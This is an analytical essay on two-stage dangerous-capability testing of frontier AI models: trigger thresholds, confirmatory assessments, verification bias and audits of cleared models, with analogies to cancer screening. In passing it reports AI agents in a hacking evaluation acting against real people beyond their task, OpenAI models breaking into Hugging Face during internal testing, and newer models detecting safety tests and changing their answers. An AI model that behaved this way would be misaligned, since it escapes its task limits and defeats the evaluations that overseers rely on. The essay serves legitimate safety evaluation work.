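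Interim restrictions can also delay the confirmatory assessment. Some of Astra's evaluations had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, even though OpenAI prioritized safety work. Exempting testers from the restrictions would be a poor solution, because testing can itself create risk when, as AISI describes, evaluators give a model internet access and switch off its safeguards.

### Outside testers

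Developers have commercial reasons to clear their own models, so an outside test is most valuable when the developer has found no danger. OpenAI's Critical rating delayed its product, which makes the rating somewhat more credible than a clearance would have been. The rating still isn't conclusive, because a reputation for powerful models can also attract customers.

Independent assessment is of limited use without good access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With *black-box* access, testers can only send the model requests and read its replies, sometimes including its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to different words. *White-box* access lets testers examine the whole model and train it further. Charnock and colleagues also argue that testers need information about the developer's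 own methods and results, and enough time to repeat or correct a test.

More access should reduce both kinds of error. Further training can reveal abilities that ordinary requests do not, and extra time lets testers check whether a success came from a flaw in the test. But more access also increases the risk of leaks and creates more work for the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a very large jump in ability could justify white-box access. A developer could apply this to a two-stage assessment by giving outside testers more access when the trigger score is higher.

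In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Staff from the four organizations will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot focuses more on alignment, safeguards and monitoring than on dangerous capabilities, but the same arrangement could give capability testers the time and information they often lack.

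### When the verdict depends on judgement

As models improve, second-stage tests can become too easy to rule out a capability, as happened in Anthropic's assessments of AI research ability. Anthropic tested whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Earlier models scored low enough on automated research tasks to rule this out, but Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic had considered a model clearly safe.

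Those tasks were much shorter than a researcher's real projects, so a high score did not show that Opus 4.5 could do the job. Anthropic then surveyed 18 of its staff who used the model heavily. None thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic ruled out the capability. Three months later, it surveyed 16 people about Opus 4.6 and reached the same conclusion, with the growing doubts already mentioned.

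The staff had seen the model work on long, messy projects, which benchmarks rarely include, so their opinion is evidence, and it may well have been right in both cases. But they worked for the company whose model they were judging, and they had mostly used it with the same tools. If better tools would have made the model much more capable, all 18 could have underestimated it. Outsiders also can't repeat such a survey the way they can rerun a benchmark.

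OpenAI still relied on tests with numerical warning levels when it assessed Astra's research ability in September 2026. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. OpenAI considered this below its High level. The result is easier to check than an opinion, but debugging is only part of a researcher's job. A score of 78% also leaves little room for improvement before this test, too, stops being useful.

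A developer could judge more reliably whether a model can replace junior researchers by giving it several weeks of their actual assignments. Senior staff would grade the model's work and that of human juniors without knowing which was which. The developer would have to decide beforehand how good the model's work must be to count as a replacement. This would be slow and expensive, and the sample would be small, but it would test the capability named in the threshold much more directly than a survey or a set of short tasks.

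## What happens when confirmation is skipped

A confirmatory assessment can take weeks of specialist work, so a developer may want to skip it after the trigger fires. The developer can treat the trigger as conclusive and apply the stronger safeguards immediately, or carry on as if the model had passed. It can also raise the first-stage threshold so that the model no longer needs an assessment.

These choices lead to very different results in the 200-model example, where the trigger refers an average of 9.8 of the 10 dangerous models and 57 harmless ones. The costs are again 100 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 1 for a confirmatory assessment. The last row assumes that trigger scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the developer raises the cutoff by one standard deviation but still assesses every model above it.

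| Policy | Expected misses | Expected false alarms | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirm every referred model** | 0.7 | 2.9 | 164 |
| **Restrict every referred model** | 0.2 | 57 | 590 |
| **Clear every referred model** | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Raise the cut, then confirm** | 1.9 | 0.6 | 215 |

Restricting every referred model gives the fewest misses, but it puts safeguards on 57 harmless models. Clearing every referred model makes the trigger useless, since the developer would miss the same 10 dangerous models if it ran no tests. Raising the trigger's cutoff nearly triples the misses, and outsiders may never notice the change.

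### Why a referral makes a poor verdict

Suppose a model sets off the trigger and has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Clearing a dangerous model means a loss of 100, and restricting a safe one means a loss of 10. The expected loss is then 5 for clearing the model, 9.5 for restricting it, and about 1.7 for referring it to the second stage. Referral is the best choice, but if there is no second stage, the developer does better to clear the model, even though the trigger fired. If clearing a dangerous model meant a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from clearing would be 50 and the expected loss from restricting would still be 9.5, so the developer should restrict the model.

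A developer that loses its second stage therefore has to reset the cut. For the bell-curve trigger used earlier, the best cut rises from a 1.6% chance of danger to 9.1%. If the developer kept the old cut and treated the trigger's result as final, it would expect about 0.6 misses and 65 false alarms among the 200 models, for a total loss of about 710. Raising the cut reduces the total loss to 426 but increases the expected misses to 2.5. A developer that finds 2.5 misses intolerable probably puts the loss from a miss above 100, and should recalculate the cut with a higher figure.

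The probability is almost the same in bowel-cancer screening in the Veneto region of Italy. *Non-compliance with colonoscopy after a positive faecal immunochemical test doubles the risk* (Zorzi, Battagello and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 4.6% of people there with a positive stool test turn out to have cancer when doctors examine the bowel with a camera (colonoscopy). Another 27.8% have advanced precancerous growths. Doctors therefore can't sensibly treat everyone with a positive stool test for cancer, or safely send them all home.

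### Patients who skip the colonoscopy

The Veneto programme offers people aged 50 to 69 a stool test every two years, phones everyone who tests positive, and offers them a free colonoscopy. Zorzi and colleagues studied 111,423 people who tested positive between 2004 and 2017. Of these, 88,013 had a colonoscopy in the programme and 23,410 did not. The researchers used regional records of cancers and deaths to estimate each group's outcomes over ten years.

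| Over ten years, per 1,000 people | Had the colonoscopy | Did not have it |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosed with bowel cancer** | 44.7 | 54.3 |
| **Died of bowel cancer** | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| **Died of any cause** | 83.4 | 164.2 |

People who skipped the colonoscopy were 2.03 times as likely to die of bowel cancer as those who had it (95% confidence interval 1.68 to 2.44), after adjustment for age, sex and whether it was their first screening round.

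That figure is hard to interpret because people who skipped the colonoscopy also died from other causes about twice as often, at roughly 148 per 1,000 compared with 77 among those who had it (bottom row of the table). A colonoscopy doesn't prevent deaths from causes such as heart attacks, so the people who skipped it were evidently less healthy to begin with. Zorzi and colleagues suggest that illness may have kept some of them from having the procedure, and that people who follow medical advice tend to live longer anyway. Some of the extra bowel-cancer deaths might therefore have happened even if everyone had attended.

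The timing of the diagnoses is better evidence that skipping the colonoscopy did harm. In the first six months, those who skipped it had a 44% lower rate of bowel-cancer diagnosis than those who attended. After that, their rate was 3.7 times as high. This reversal would be expected if colonoscopies found existing cancers early and allowed doctors to remove growths before they became cancerous. Poor general health is unlikely to explain it. The study may understate the harm, because some people in the "skipped" group had a colonoscopy elsewhere. About 5.4% had one at another public clinic within a year, and an unknown number went to private clinics.

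A Swedish study shows more clearly what the second stage adds. In *Colorectal Cancer Risk With Negative Colonoscopy or Nonadherence After Positive FOBT Screening*, Heyman, Saraste and colleagues (2026) followed people in Stockholm and Gotland from six months after a positive stool test. Among 1,662 who skipped the colonoscopy, doctors later diagnosed 56 bowel cancers, 4.2 times the number expected from rates in the general population. This ratio doesn't measure the harm of skipping, since people who test positive are already at higher risk and the researchers adjusted only for age. Among 8,433 people whose colonoscopy found nothing serious, the later cancer rate was about half that of the general population. The stool test alone would have classed all of these people as high risk.

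Most of the money also goes to the second stage. Heyman and colleagues note that Swedish doctors recall only about 2% of people for a colonoscopy, but the colonoscopies cost more than twice as much as the entire stool-testing programme. *Prevalence, determinants, and barriers to follow-up colonoscopy after a positive fecal immunochemical test* cites completion rates from over 79% in some European programmes to about 30% in an American Medicaid plan. If an AI developer assessed a random 79% of referred models and released the rest as if they were harmless, expected misses in the 200-model example would rise from 0.7 to 2.6. If it assessed only 30%, they would rise to 7.2.

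Confirmation is unlikely to be skipped at random. In *Fecal Immunochemical Testing for Colorectal Cancer Prevention in Two Public Hospitals*, fewer than half of the patients with positive tests had a colonoscopy. Those who didn't were slightly older than those who did, although the risk of bowel cancer rises with age. A developer might likewise be most tempted to skip the confirmatory assessment for its most capable models, because delaying them costs the most revenue.

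We can't use the medical figures to estimate how much harm skipping confirmation would do in AI. A colonoscopy can remove dangerous growths as well as find them, while a capability assessment protects nobody until the developer acts on the result. A developer that skips an assessment also mostly endangers other people, whereas patients who skip a colonoscopy mostly endanger themselves.

### Releases before the assessment is complete

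Clear public examples of an AI developer ignoring its own trigger are hard to find, and a developer that did so would have little reason to announce it. The closest cases involve unfinished assessments, tests on earlier model versions, and late reports.

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 before it had determined whether the model had reached its capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached an early alert threshold for these weapons and needed further study. The company believed that additional safeguards, including blocking dangerous answers, monitoring use and closing abusive accounts, dealt with the risks it had found. Its protection against theft of the model already met the level required for the capability threshold. The company also pointed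 out that making such weapons takes restricted materials and specialised skills.

Google DeepMind therefore did not treat Deep Think as cleared. But the public could use the model before anyone knew the result of the second stage, so safety depended on the safeguards working.

A developer can also complete the assessment on a slightly different model from the final one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the full set of CBRN tests covered a similar earlier version. The final version had only limited additional tests, because general capability tests had shown no material change. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating weeks of work for a small update. But Google DeepMind was relying on quick, general tests to decide whether the thorough results still applied, so any specialised ability the model gained between the two versions would have been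 easy to overlook.

Outsiders may have little way to tell whether a developer skipped a test, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released the model without a model card, the document in which it normally publishes safety results. A spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming, but a week after first receiving that statement, Fortune had still seen no model card. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks late. A late report doesn't show that the developer skipped any tests, but outsiders can't check until the report is published.

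### Safeguards before a verdict

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it was uncertain whether the model had reached a capability threshold. The threshold was the ability to give significant help with CBRN weapons to people with basic scientific training. Anthropic said its policy required the stronger protections for any model that had reached a threshold, and also for any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below one.

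Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, and noted that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold. Soon after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model in advance, because it wanted them ready before they were necessary and expected the first version to need improvement.

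The main safeguard against misuse was a set of AI classifiers that checked what users asked and what the model answered. At first they blocked only a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They added moderately to computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate requests, though vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic planned to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove the protections if the model was below the threshold. Even with these protections in place, it also had to establish that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4.

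OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking in February 2026, when it applied the safeguards for its "High" capability level to GPT-5.3-Codex without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, in which models solve professional hacking challenges, exploit real flaws in web applications, and attack a simulated network. OpenAI considers success on all three necessary for High but not sufficient, partly because the simulated network had no defenders and fewer distractions than a real one. All earlier models had fallen short on at least one test, which had helped OpenAI conclude that they were below High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer use that argument. In March 2026, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI used High cybersecurity safeguards on a general-purpose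 model for the first time.

The public can easily mistake a precaution for a finding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026), even though OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the evidence was not definitive. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about how reaching ASL-3 differs from being treated as if at ASL-3. If people believe the developer has already confirmed the danger, a later clearance will look like a retreat, even if it rests on better evidence.

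### When precaution is better than confirmation

Whether a developer should restrict every referred model without confirmation depends largely on how burdensome the safeguards are. In the 200-model example, each false alarm counts as a loss of 10, and at that level restricting them all is worse than confirming them unless a miss counts as a loss of more than about 970. If the loss from a false alarm fell below about 2.1, restriction would be better, because the safeguards would cause less loss than the assessments and extra misses that come with confirmation.

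Classifiers that most users never notice might well be light enough to use without confirmation, but cancelling a release would be too drastic. There is little public evidence about the drawbacks of measures between these two. Google DeepMind reports that Deep Think scored 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at following instructions while remaining safe, and sometimes refused harmless requests. But those results concern the model's general behaviour, so the CBRN safeguards may have had little to do with them.

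The calculation also assumes that safeguards work perfectly. Anthropic reports that outside researchers and its own testers found a small number of potentially effective ways around the classifiers, and that it then identified fixes. If safeguards prevent only 90% of the harm, restricting a dangerous model still leaves an expected loss of 10. That is much less than the loss from a miss, but a developer that knew the model was dangerous might choose stronger safeguards or not release it.

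Precaution saves time because the developer can release a model without waiting for confirmation, but the developer may never learn whether the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology too, as it had with other recent models. The model scored below the median expert on one test of laboratory troubleshooting and above on another. Keeping the safeguards was reasonable given such mixed results, but the label doesn't show how dangerous the model is or how close it is to the next threshold. The developer also doesn't learn how often its trigger gives false alarms.

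Precautionary safeguards therefore work best as protection while the second stage continues, as with OpenAI's Astra before its rating was confirmed. When applying them, a developer could set a date for finishing the assessment. Otherwise the work is easy to postpone, since the model is already on sale and the result could only show whether the restrictions were necessary.

If restrictions apply automatically whenever the trigger fires, the developer has more reason to want it to fire less often. The developer may then raise the trigger's threshold, making it more likely to miss the dangerous capabilities that the precautionary approach was meant to catch.

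### Moving the cut after it fires

One rule lets Google move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, but only if the company assesses the model and finds that the risks remain acceptable and the model's abilities are still "distant" from the capability threshold. Google may also adjust alert thresholds if rapid progress makes the safety margin too small.

There is a good case for this rule, because an alert threshold is only an estimate and a fuller assessment provides evidence about whether it is set correctly. If several models in a row set off the alert and thorough tests find them all far from dangerous, raising the threshold would free experts for more useful work. Google also has to assess the model before it moves the threshold, so the rule doesn't let it skip the second stage for that model.

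A single false alarm, however, is very weak evidence that the cut is too low. In the 200-model example, about 85% of referred models are harmless even when the cut is where the developer wants it. The next table shows what would happen if the developer raised the cut by half a standard deviation after each of four false alarms, assuming scores follow bell curves.

| Times the developer has raised the cut | Harmless models referred, out of 190 | Dangerous models the trigger misses, out of 10 |
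|---|---|---|
| **0** | 57 | 0.2 |
| **1** | 29 | 0.6 |
| **2** | 12 | 1.5 |
| **3** | 4 | 2.9 |
| **4** | 1 | 4.8 |

Each increase would seem justified because it would follow a false alarm. After four increases, the trigger would miss nearly half of the dangerous models, but it would refer so few harmless ones that the developer might think it had become very accurate.

Google DeepMind changed its CBRN thresholds soon after Deep Think set off the alert. In August 2025, the capability threshold covered significant help to a "low-resourced actor" that substantially increased the ability to cause a mass casualty event. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had sharpened its definitions to focus on the most critical threats. The new threshold covered help to low- and medium-resourced actors in particular scenarios, leading to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

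In November, Google DeepMind reported that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the capability threshold. It also placed Gemini 3 Pro below the CBRN alert threshold under the revised framework. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had done significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, and notably better than Deep Think at planning DNA cloning. Its score on a test of virology troubleshooting had not changed significantly. Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold at least partly because Google DeepMind had changed what the threshold measured.

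The change may still have been an improvement. Google DeepMind argues that the revised framework better reflects real-world harm, and multiple-choice scores are only indirect evidence of such harm. Its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and lacked the detail that less capable attackers would need, and the outside testers' results were consistent with this. The company also kept its CBRN safeguards, which greatly reduces the harm if the new threshold is too high. In April 2026 it added a lower "tracked" level for CBRN attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. But outsiders could have judged the change more easily if Google DeepMind had also published whether Gemini 3 Pro reached the old alert threshold.

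Google DeepMind has handled hacking more straightforwardly, following repeated alerts with more testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro all reached the cybersecurity alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older test, but completed none of the 13 in a newer version from start to finish. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for its successor, reports that the company did extra testing because earlier models had reached the alert threshold. The company found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the capability threshold.

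A developer can also get a similar effect by leaving the cutoff alone and weakening the safeguards that follow. In May 2025, the month it first released a model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. After it, the same capability finding required somewhat less protection.

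To prevent convenient changes to the threshold, a developer could judge the model that set off the trigger by the old threshold and apply the new one only to later models. It could also have someone outside the product team approve the change, and report results under both thresholds for a while.

Even a careful developer is unlikely to have enough data to justify a higher cut from false alarms alone. To show with 95% confidence that the share of harmful models between the old and new cuts is below the 1.6% limit for referral, it would need about 190 models in that range, all found harmless by a perfect confirmatory assessment. No developer has close to that many, so the case for moving a cut must rest mainly on expert arguments about how a capability leads to harm. Outsiders can judge those arguments only if the developer publishes them.

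## Finding the models the first stage wrongly cleared

A developer that gives the confirmatory assessment only to referred models will discover many of its trigger's false alarms but none of its misses, so its records will make the trigger look more sensitive than it is. Statisticians call this *verification bias*. It also affects the two-part clinical examinations, where nobody tests the excused students further. Researchers often overlook it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976–1980.

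### The Begg and Greenes correction

Suppose a trigger refers 100 of 1,000 cases, and the confirmatory assessment finds that 40 of those 100 are positive. The trigger has caught every known positive, but its sensitivity is still unknown because any positives it missed are among the 900 cleared cases, which haven't been assessed. The tester therefore draws 90 of the cleared cases at random, gives them the confirmatory assessment too, and finds one positive. Assume for now that the assessment makes no mistakes.

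| | Cases | Fully tested | Found positive | Estimated positives in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Referred** | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| **Cleared** | 900 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

Counting only the tested cases gives a sensitivity of 40/41, or about 98%. But the tester examined every referred case and only a tenth of the cleared ones, so the one miss represents about ten. The corrected sensitivity is 40/50, or 80%. The same correction raises specificity from 60% to 94%.

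Begg and Greenes published the general method in 1983. If N1 cases are referred and N0 cleared, and p1 and p0 are the shares of *tested* cases in each group that turn out positive, then

Corrected sensitivity = N1 × p1 / (N1 × p1 + N0 × p0)

The method assumes that, among cases with the same first-stage result, which ones get tested is unrelated to whether they are really positive. Choosing them at random ensures this. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, describe a prostate-cancer study in which 221 men had negative results on all three screening tests. The only one who had a biopsy was chosen because a computer system had spotted a suspicious area on his scan. The correction would have to treat him as typical of the other 220. Day and colleagues pass on the advice to verify a random share of the people who test negative.

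The same mistake could make an AI developer's estimate of sensitivity too low or too high. If staff audit the 90 cleared models that worry them most and find five dangerous ones, the formula scales these up to 50 misses and gives a sensitivity of 44%, even if the trigger missed only ten models in total. If they audit the weakest 90 and find none, the formula gives a sensitivity of 100%.

Choosing which cleared cases to check by order of arrival can also bias the result. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* reports a study that planned to follow all 85 participants it had flagged as at risk, but only the first 92 of the 205 it had classed as low-risk. The order may not have mattered in that study, but models cleared in December are likely to be more capable than those cleared in January, so an audit of the year's first few would tend to underestimate how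 many models were wrongly cleared.

### How much depends on one case

The estimate of 80% rests on a single positive among the 90 audited cases.

| Positives found among the 90 | Estimated misses | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 100% |
| **1** | 10 | 80% |
| **2** | 20 | 67% |
| **3** | 30 | 57% |

With one positive in 90, the 95% confidence interval for the number of misses among the 900 cleared cases runs from one to about 53. The trigger's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 98%.

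Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that published studies have the same weakness. One study of a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer, reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because the test missed no cases among the women who were examined. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. In a simulated screening study of 5,000 people, with 10% verified, the estimate of the test's overall accuracy was about as imprecise as one from 100 fully verified people. The usual method of resampling the data to get a confidence interval doesn't help when the data contain no misses, because the resamples won't contain any either.

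False positives in the confirmatory assessment can also make the trigger look less sensitive than it is. With the 95% specificity used in earlier examples, the assessment would wrongly flag four or five of 90 harmless models. Scaled up tenfold, these would look like about 45 misses, and the estimated sensitivity would fall to 47% even if the trigger had missed nothing. A developer should therefore re-examine every positive in an audit, preferably with a different test, before counting it as a miss.

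The measured miss rate also depends on what counts as a positive. *Getting It Right* describes a trial of nearly 19,000 men with low scores on the standard blood test for prostate cancer, all of whom were offered a biopsy after seven years. In the placebo group, 24.4% had cancer, and more than half of those men had had normal blood tests and physical examinations throughout. Counting every one of these cancers as a miss would exaggerate the problem, because some prostate cancers grow so slowly that they never harm anyone. An audit of AI models could similarly exaggerate the miss rate if it counted any sign of dangerous knowledge as a miss, instead of applying the capability threshold.

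### Auditing cleared models

Every few months, a developer could pick some of its cleared models at random and send them for confirmatory assessment. Someone outside the product team should pick them after the trigger results are final, so that nobody can influence the choice. The selection should include *checkpoints*, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training, because the version tested is not always the one released. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi complained that OpenAI's published safety tests of o1 covered a substantially weaker version than the one it launched.

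Wrongly cleared models are probably most common just below the first-stage cutoff. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, the run, and the *scaffold* (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). A model that scored two points below the cutoff might therefore have been referred for confirmatory assessment in another run.

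The developer can therefore sample more heavily just below the cut, as long as the results are weighted to correct for it. Suppose that 100 of the 900 cleared models scored just below the cut and include eight of the ten misses, while the other 800 include two. The developer audits 40 of the first group and 50 of the second. Each miss found in the first group then counts as 100/40, or 2.5 misses, and each one found in the second counts as 800/50, or 16. On average, the developer would find about three missed models, compared with one if the 90 were drawn at random from all 900. The typical error in the estimated number of misses would fall from about nine to about six. Without the weights, the developer would estimate about 33 misses on average instead of ten.

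Models that score low on the trigger still need auditing. A dangerous model that scored just below the threshold may have been missed by chance, but one that scored far below it suggests that the trigger can't detect some kinds of dangerous model.

With the losses assumed earlier, clearing a model that has a 1-in-90 chance of being dangerous has an expected loss of 1.1, and assessing it has one of about 1.55. Auditing 90 such models therefore directly adds about 40 to the total expected loss, but it shows the developer how good the trigger is. If the loss from a miss is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss per model is 11 for clearing and about 2 for assessing. The audit then reduces the total expected loss, and the developer should also lower the cut.

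Full tests carry risks. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered their design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced in October that most evaluations could resume. An audit sends more models through tests like these, including many that will prove harmless, so the developer needs the same precautions for a cleared model as for a referred one.

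Auditing paperwork is not enough to find wrongly cleared models. METR's template requires a yearly outside check that the developer has followed its policy, and a full evaluation every six months once its models have crossed a threshold. Neither would uncover a dangerous model that stayed below every threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers in that position can find weak reasoning but not an ability that the developer's own tests failed to bring out.

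### Retesting old models

A developer can also use newer elicitation to retest models it cleared a year or two ago. A high score may then mean that the original clearance was right at the time but no longer holds. If the developer limits the retest to methods that were available at the time, a high score means that the original test was badly run.

The best published evidence that earlier tests can miss an ability comes from hacking evaluations with larger token budgets. Tokens are the small units of text that models read and write, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, for models to complete it 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 40 minutes to about four hours. A developer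 with a first-stage threshold of two hours would have cleared this model under the smaller cap but referred it for further assessment under the larger one. AISI also found that no model could finish one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

These were measurements, not release decisions. More computing also doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

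Retesting with a larger token budget can be cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a 50-million-token run costs around $10 on average, although a full assessment needs many tasks and repeats. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra budget than newer ones, so retests of old models may understate how much capability small-budget tests miss in current models.

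Retests also have to use the same tasks and tools for every model, or the comparison will confuse changes in the models with changes in the test. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released over 18 months on the same two simulated networks at several budgets. A developer could do the same with its own older models if it keeps them and the original test records.

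Other published cases are less clear. No model had completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system until a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Anyone who had relied on the earlier checkpoint's failure would have misjudged the newer one, but the model had changed, so the earlier result may have been correct.

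The Hugging Face break-in isn't a clear first-stage miss either. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, High for hacking. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that several benchmarks and expert assessments had given good reason to expect frontier models could carry out such an attack.

It is hard to find unambiguous published examples of a trigger clearing a model that a full assessment later found to be dangerous. That is only weak evidence that triggers work, because developers who don't assess cleared models would have no such cases to publish.

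### Too few models to measure a miss rate

Medical researchers can audit a small share of cleared patients and still examine hundreds. In a Swiss study of cervical screening, *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal is directly proportional*, doctors examined 502 women with two negative tests, which was 4% of that group. A developer that clears ten models a year can't audit the same share, because 4% of ten is less than one model.

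Even if a developer audits all ten models and finds none dangerous, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of such models are dangerous.

Auditing more checkpoints of the same models adds less information than auditing more models, because checkpoints of one model have mostly the same training data and weaknesses. Suppose the developer audits 20 checkpoints from each of the ten models, 200 in all. If the correlation between results for checkpoints of the same model is 0.8, the 200 checkpoints provide about as much information as 12 independent models. They are still worth testing because the results can show when an ability appeared.

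Pooling results from several developers would help more. If ten developers each audited ten cleared models and found nothing, the upper limit would fall from 26% to about 3%. That is still above 1.6%, the chance of danger at which a developer should refer a model under the earlier costs, so ten developers would need about two years of clean audits to get below it.

The developers would first have to agree on what counts as dangerous, and use similar triggers and confirmatory assessments. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for such tests, notes that existing evaluations are often specific to one company or cover a single capability, and their results can't be combined into one profile. Each developer would also have to record how it chose the audited models, what tools and budgets it used, and how many audits found nothing. The pooled miss rate would be far too high if developers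 reported only the audits that found something, and too low if they reported only the reassuring ones.

Companies may be unwilling to show competitors where their models are dangerous, so a government body would probably have to hold the data. The EU's AI Office is one candidate. Companies that follow the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) already send it a report on each model before putting it on the market, and promise to keep the report up to date. An average across developers could still hide one with a very poor trigger, so the body should also compare developers where there is enough data.

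### Misses that a random audit can't find

An audit can find only the dangerous models that the confirmatory assessment can detect. In the 1,000-case example, suppose the assessment detects all the dangerous models that the trigger referred but only half of those it cleared. The one positive in the audit then represents about 20 misses instead of ten, and the trigger's sensitivity is 67% instead of 80%. If the assessment detects none of the dangerous models that the trigger cleared, the audit will find nothing however many models it includes, and the corrected estimate of sensitivity will be 100%.

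In one inexpensive cervical screening test, for example, a health worker looks for abnormal areas on the cervix. The confirmatory examination, colposcopy, relies on similar visual cues. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing* suggests that this overlap may have led other studies to overestimate the visual test's sensitivity.

With AI models, the most likely shared cause of errors in both stages is weak elicitation. *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a former evaluator who was disappointed that developers still did not routinely fine-tune models for the specific dangerous task, almost three years after his team began working on such tests. Newer models can also often detect that they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), so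 they may behave differently in both stages.

The developer would do better to test a few cleared models much more intensively than either stage normally does, since a larger sample solves none of these problems. A separate team could fine-tune the models on the dangerous task, build new tools for them, and keep raising the token budget until the scores level off. Five such tests are too few to measure a miss rate, but if even one model succeeded at the task, that would reveal a fault that 90 ordinary assessments had missed.

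### Monitoring after release

Monitoring models after release can catch some capabilities that both stages would miss, because users try things that testers didn't think of. Companies that sign the EU code agree to do this monitoring and to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Reports of misuse, or of outsiders getting a model to do something its developer thought it couldn't, should lead to a new confirmatory assessment even if the model's benchmark scores haven't changed.

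The main drawback is that the evidence may arrive only after someone has been harmed. Outsiders may also find it before the developer does. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own models, which were running in an internal test. If a company can be slow to recognise the actions of models on its own systems, it will have more trouble with a model that strangers have downloaded and run privately.

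Monitoring is also a poor way to estimate how many misses there are. Doctors can follow people who tested negative and count later cancers, because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually. But a model's dangerous ability may go unnoticed until somebody tries to use it. Suppose each missed model has a 10% chance per year of causing an incident that investigators trace back to it. A developer that had released five such models would still have a 59% chance of a year with no traced incidents.
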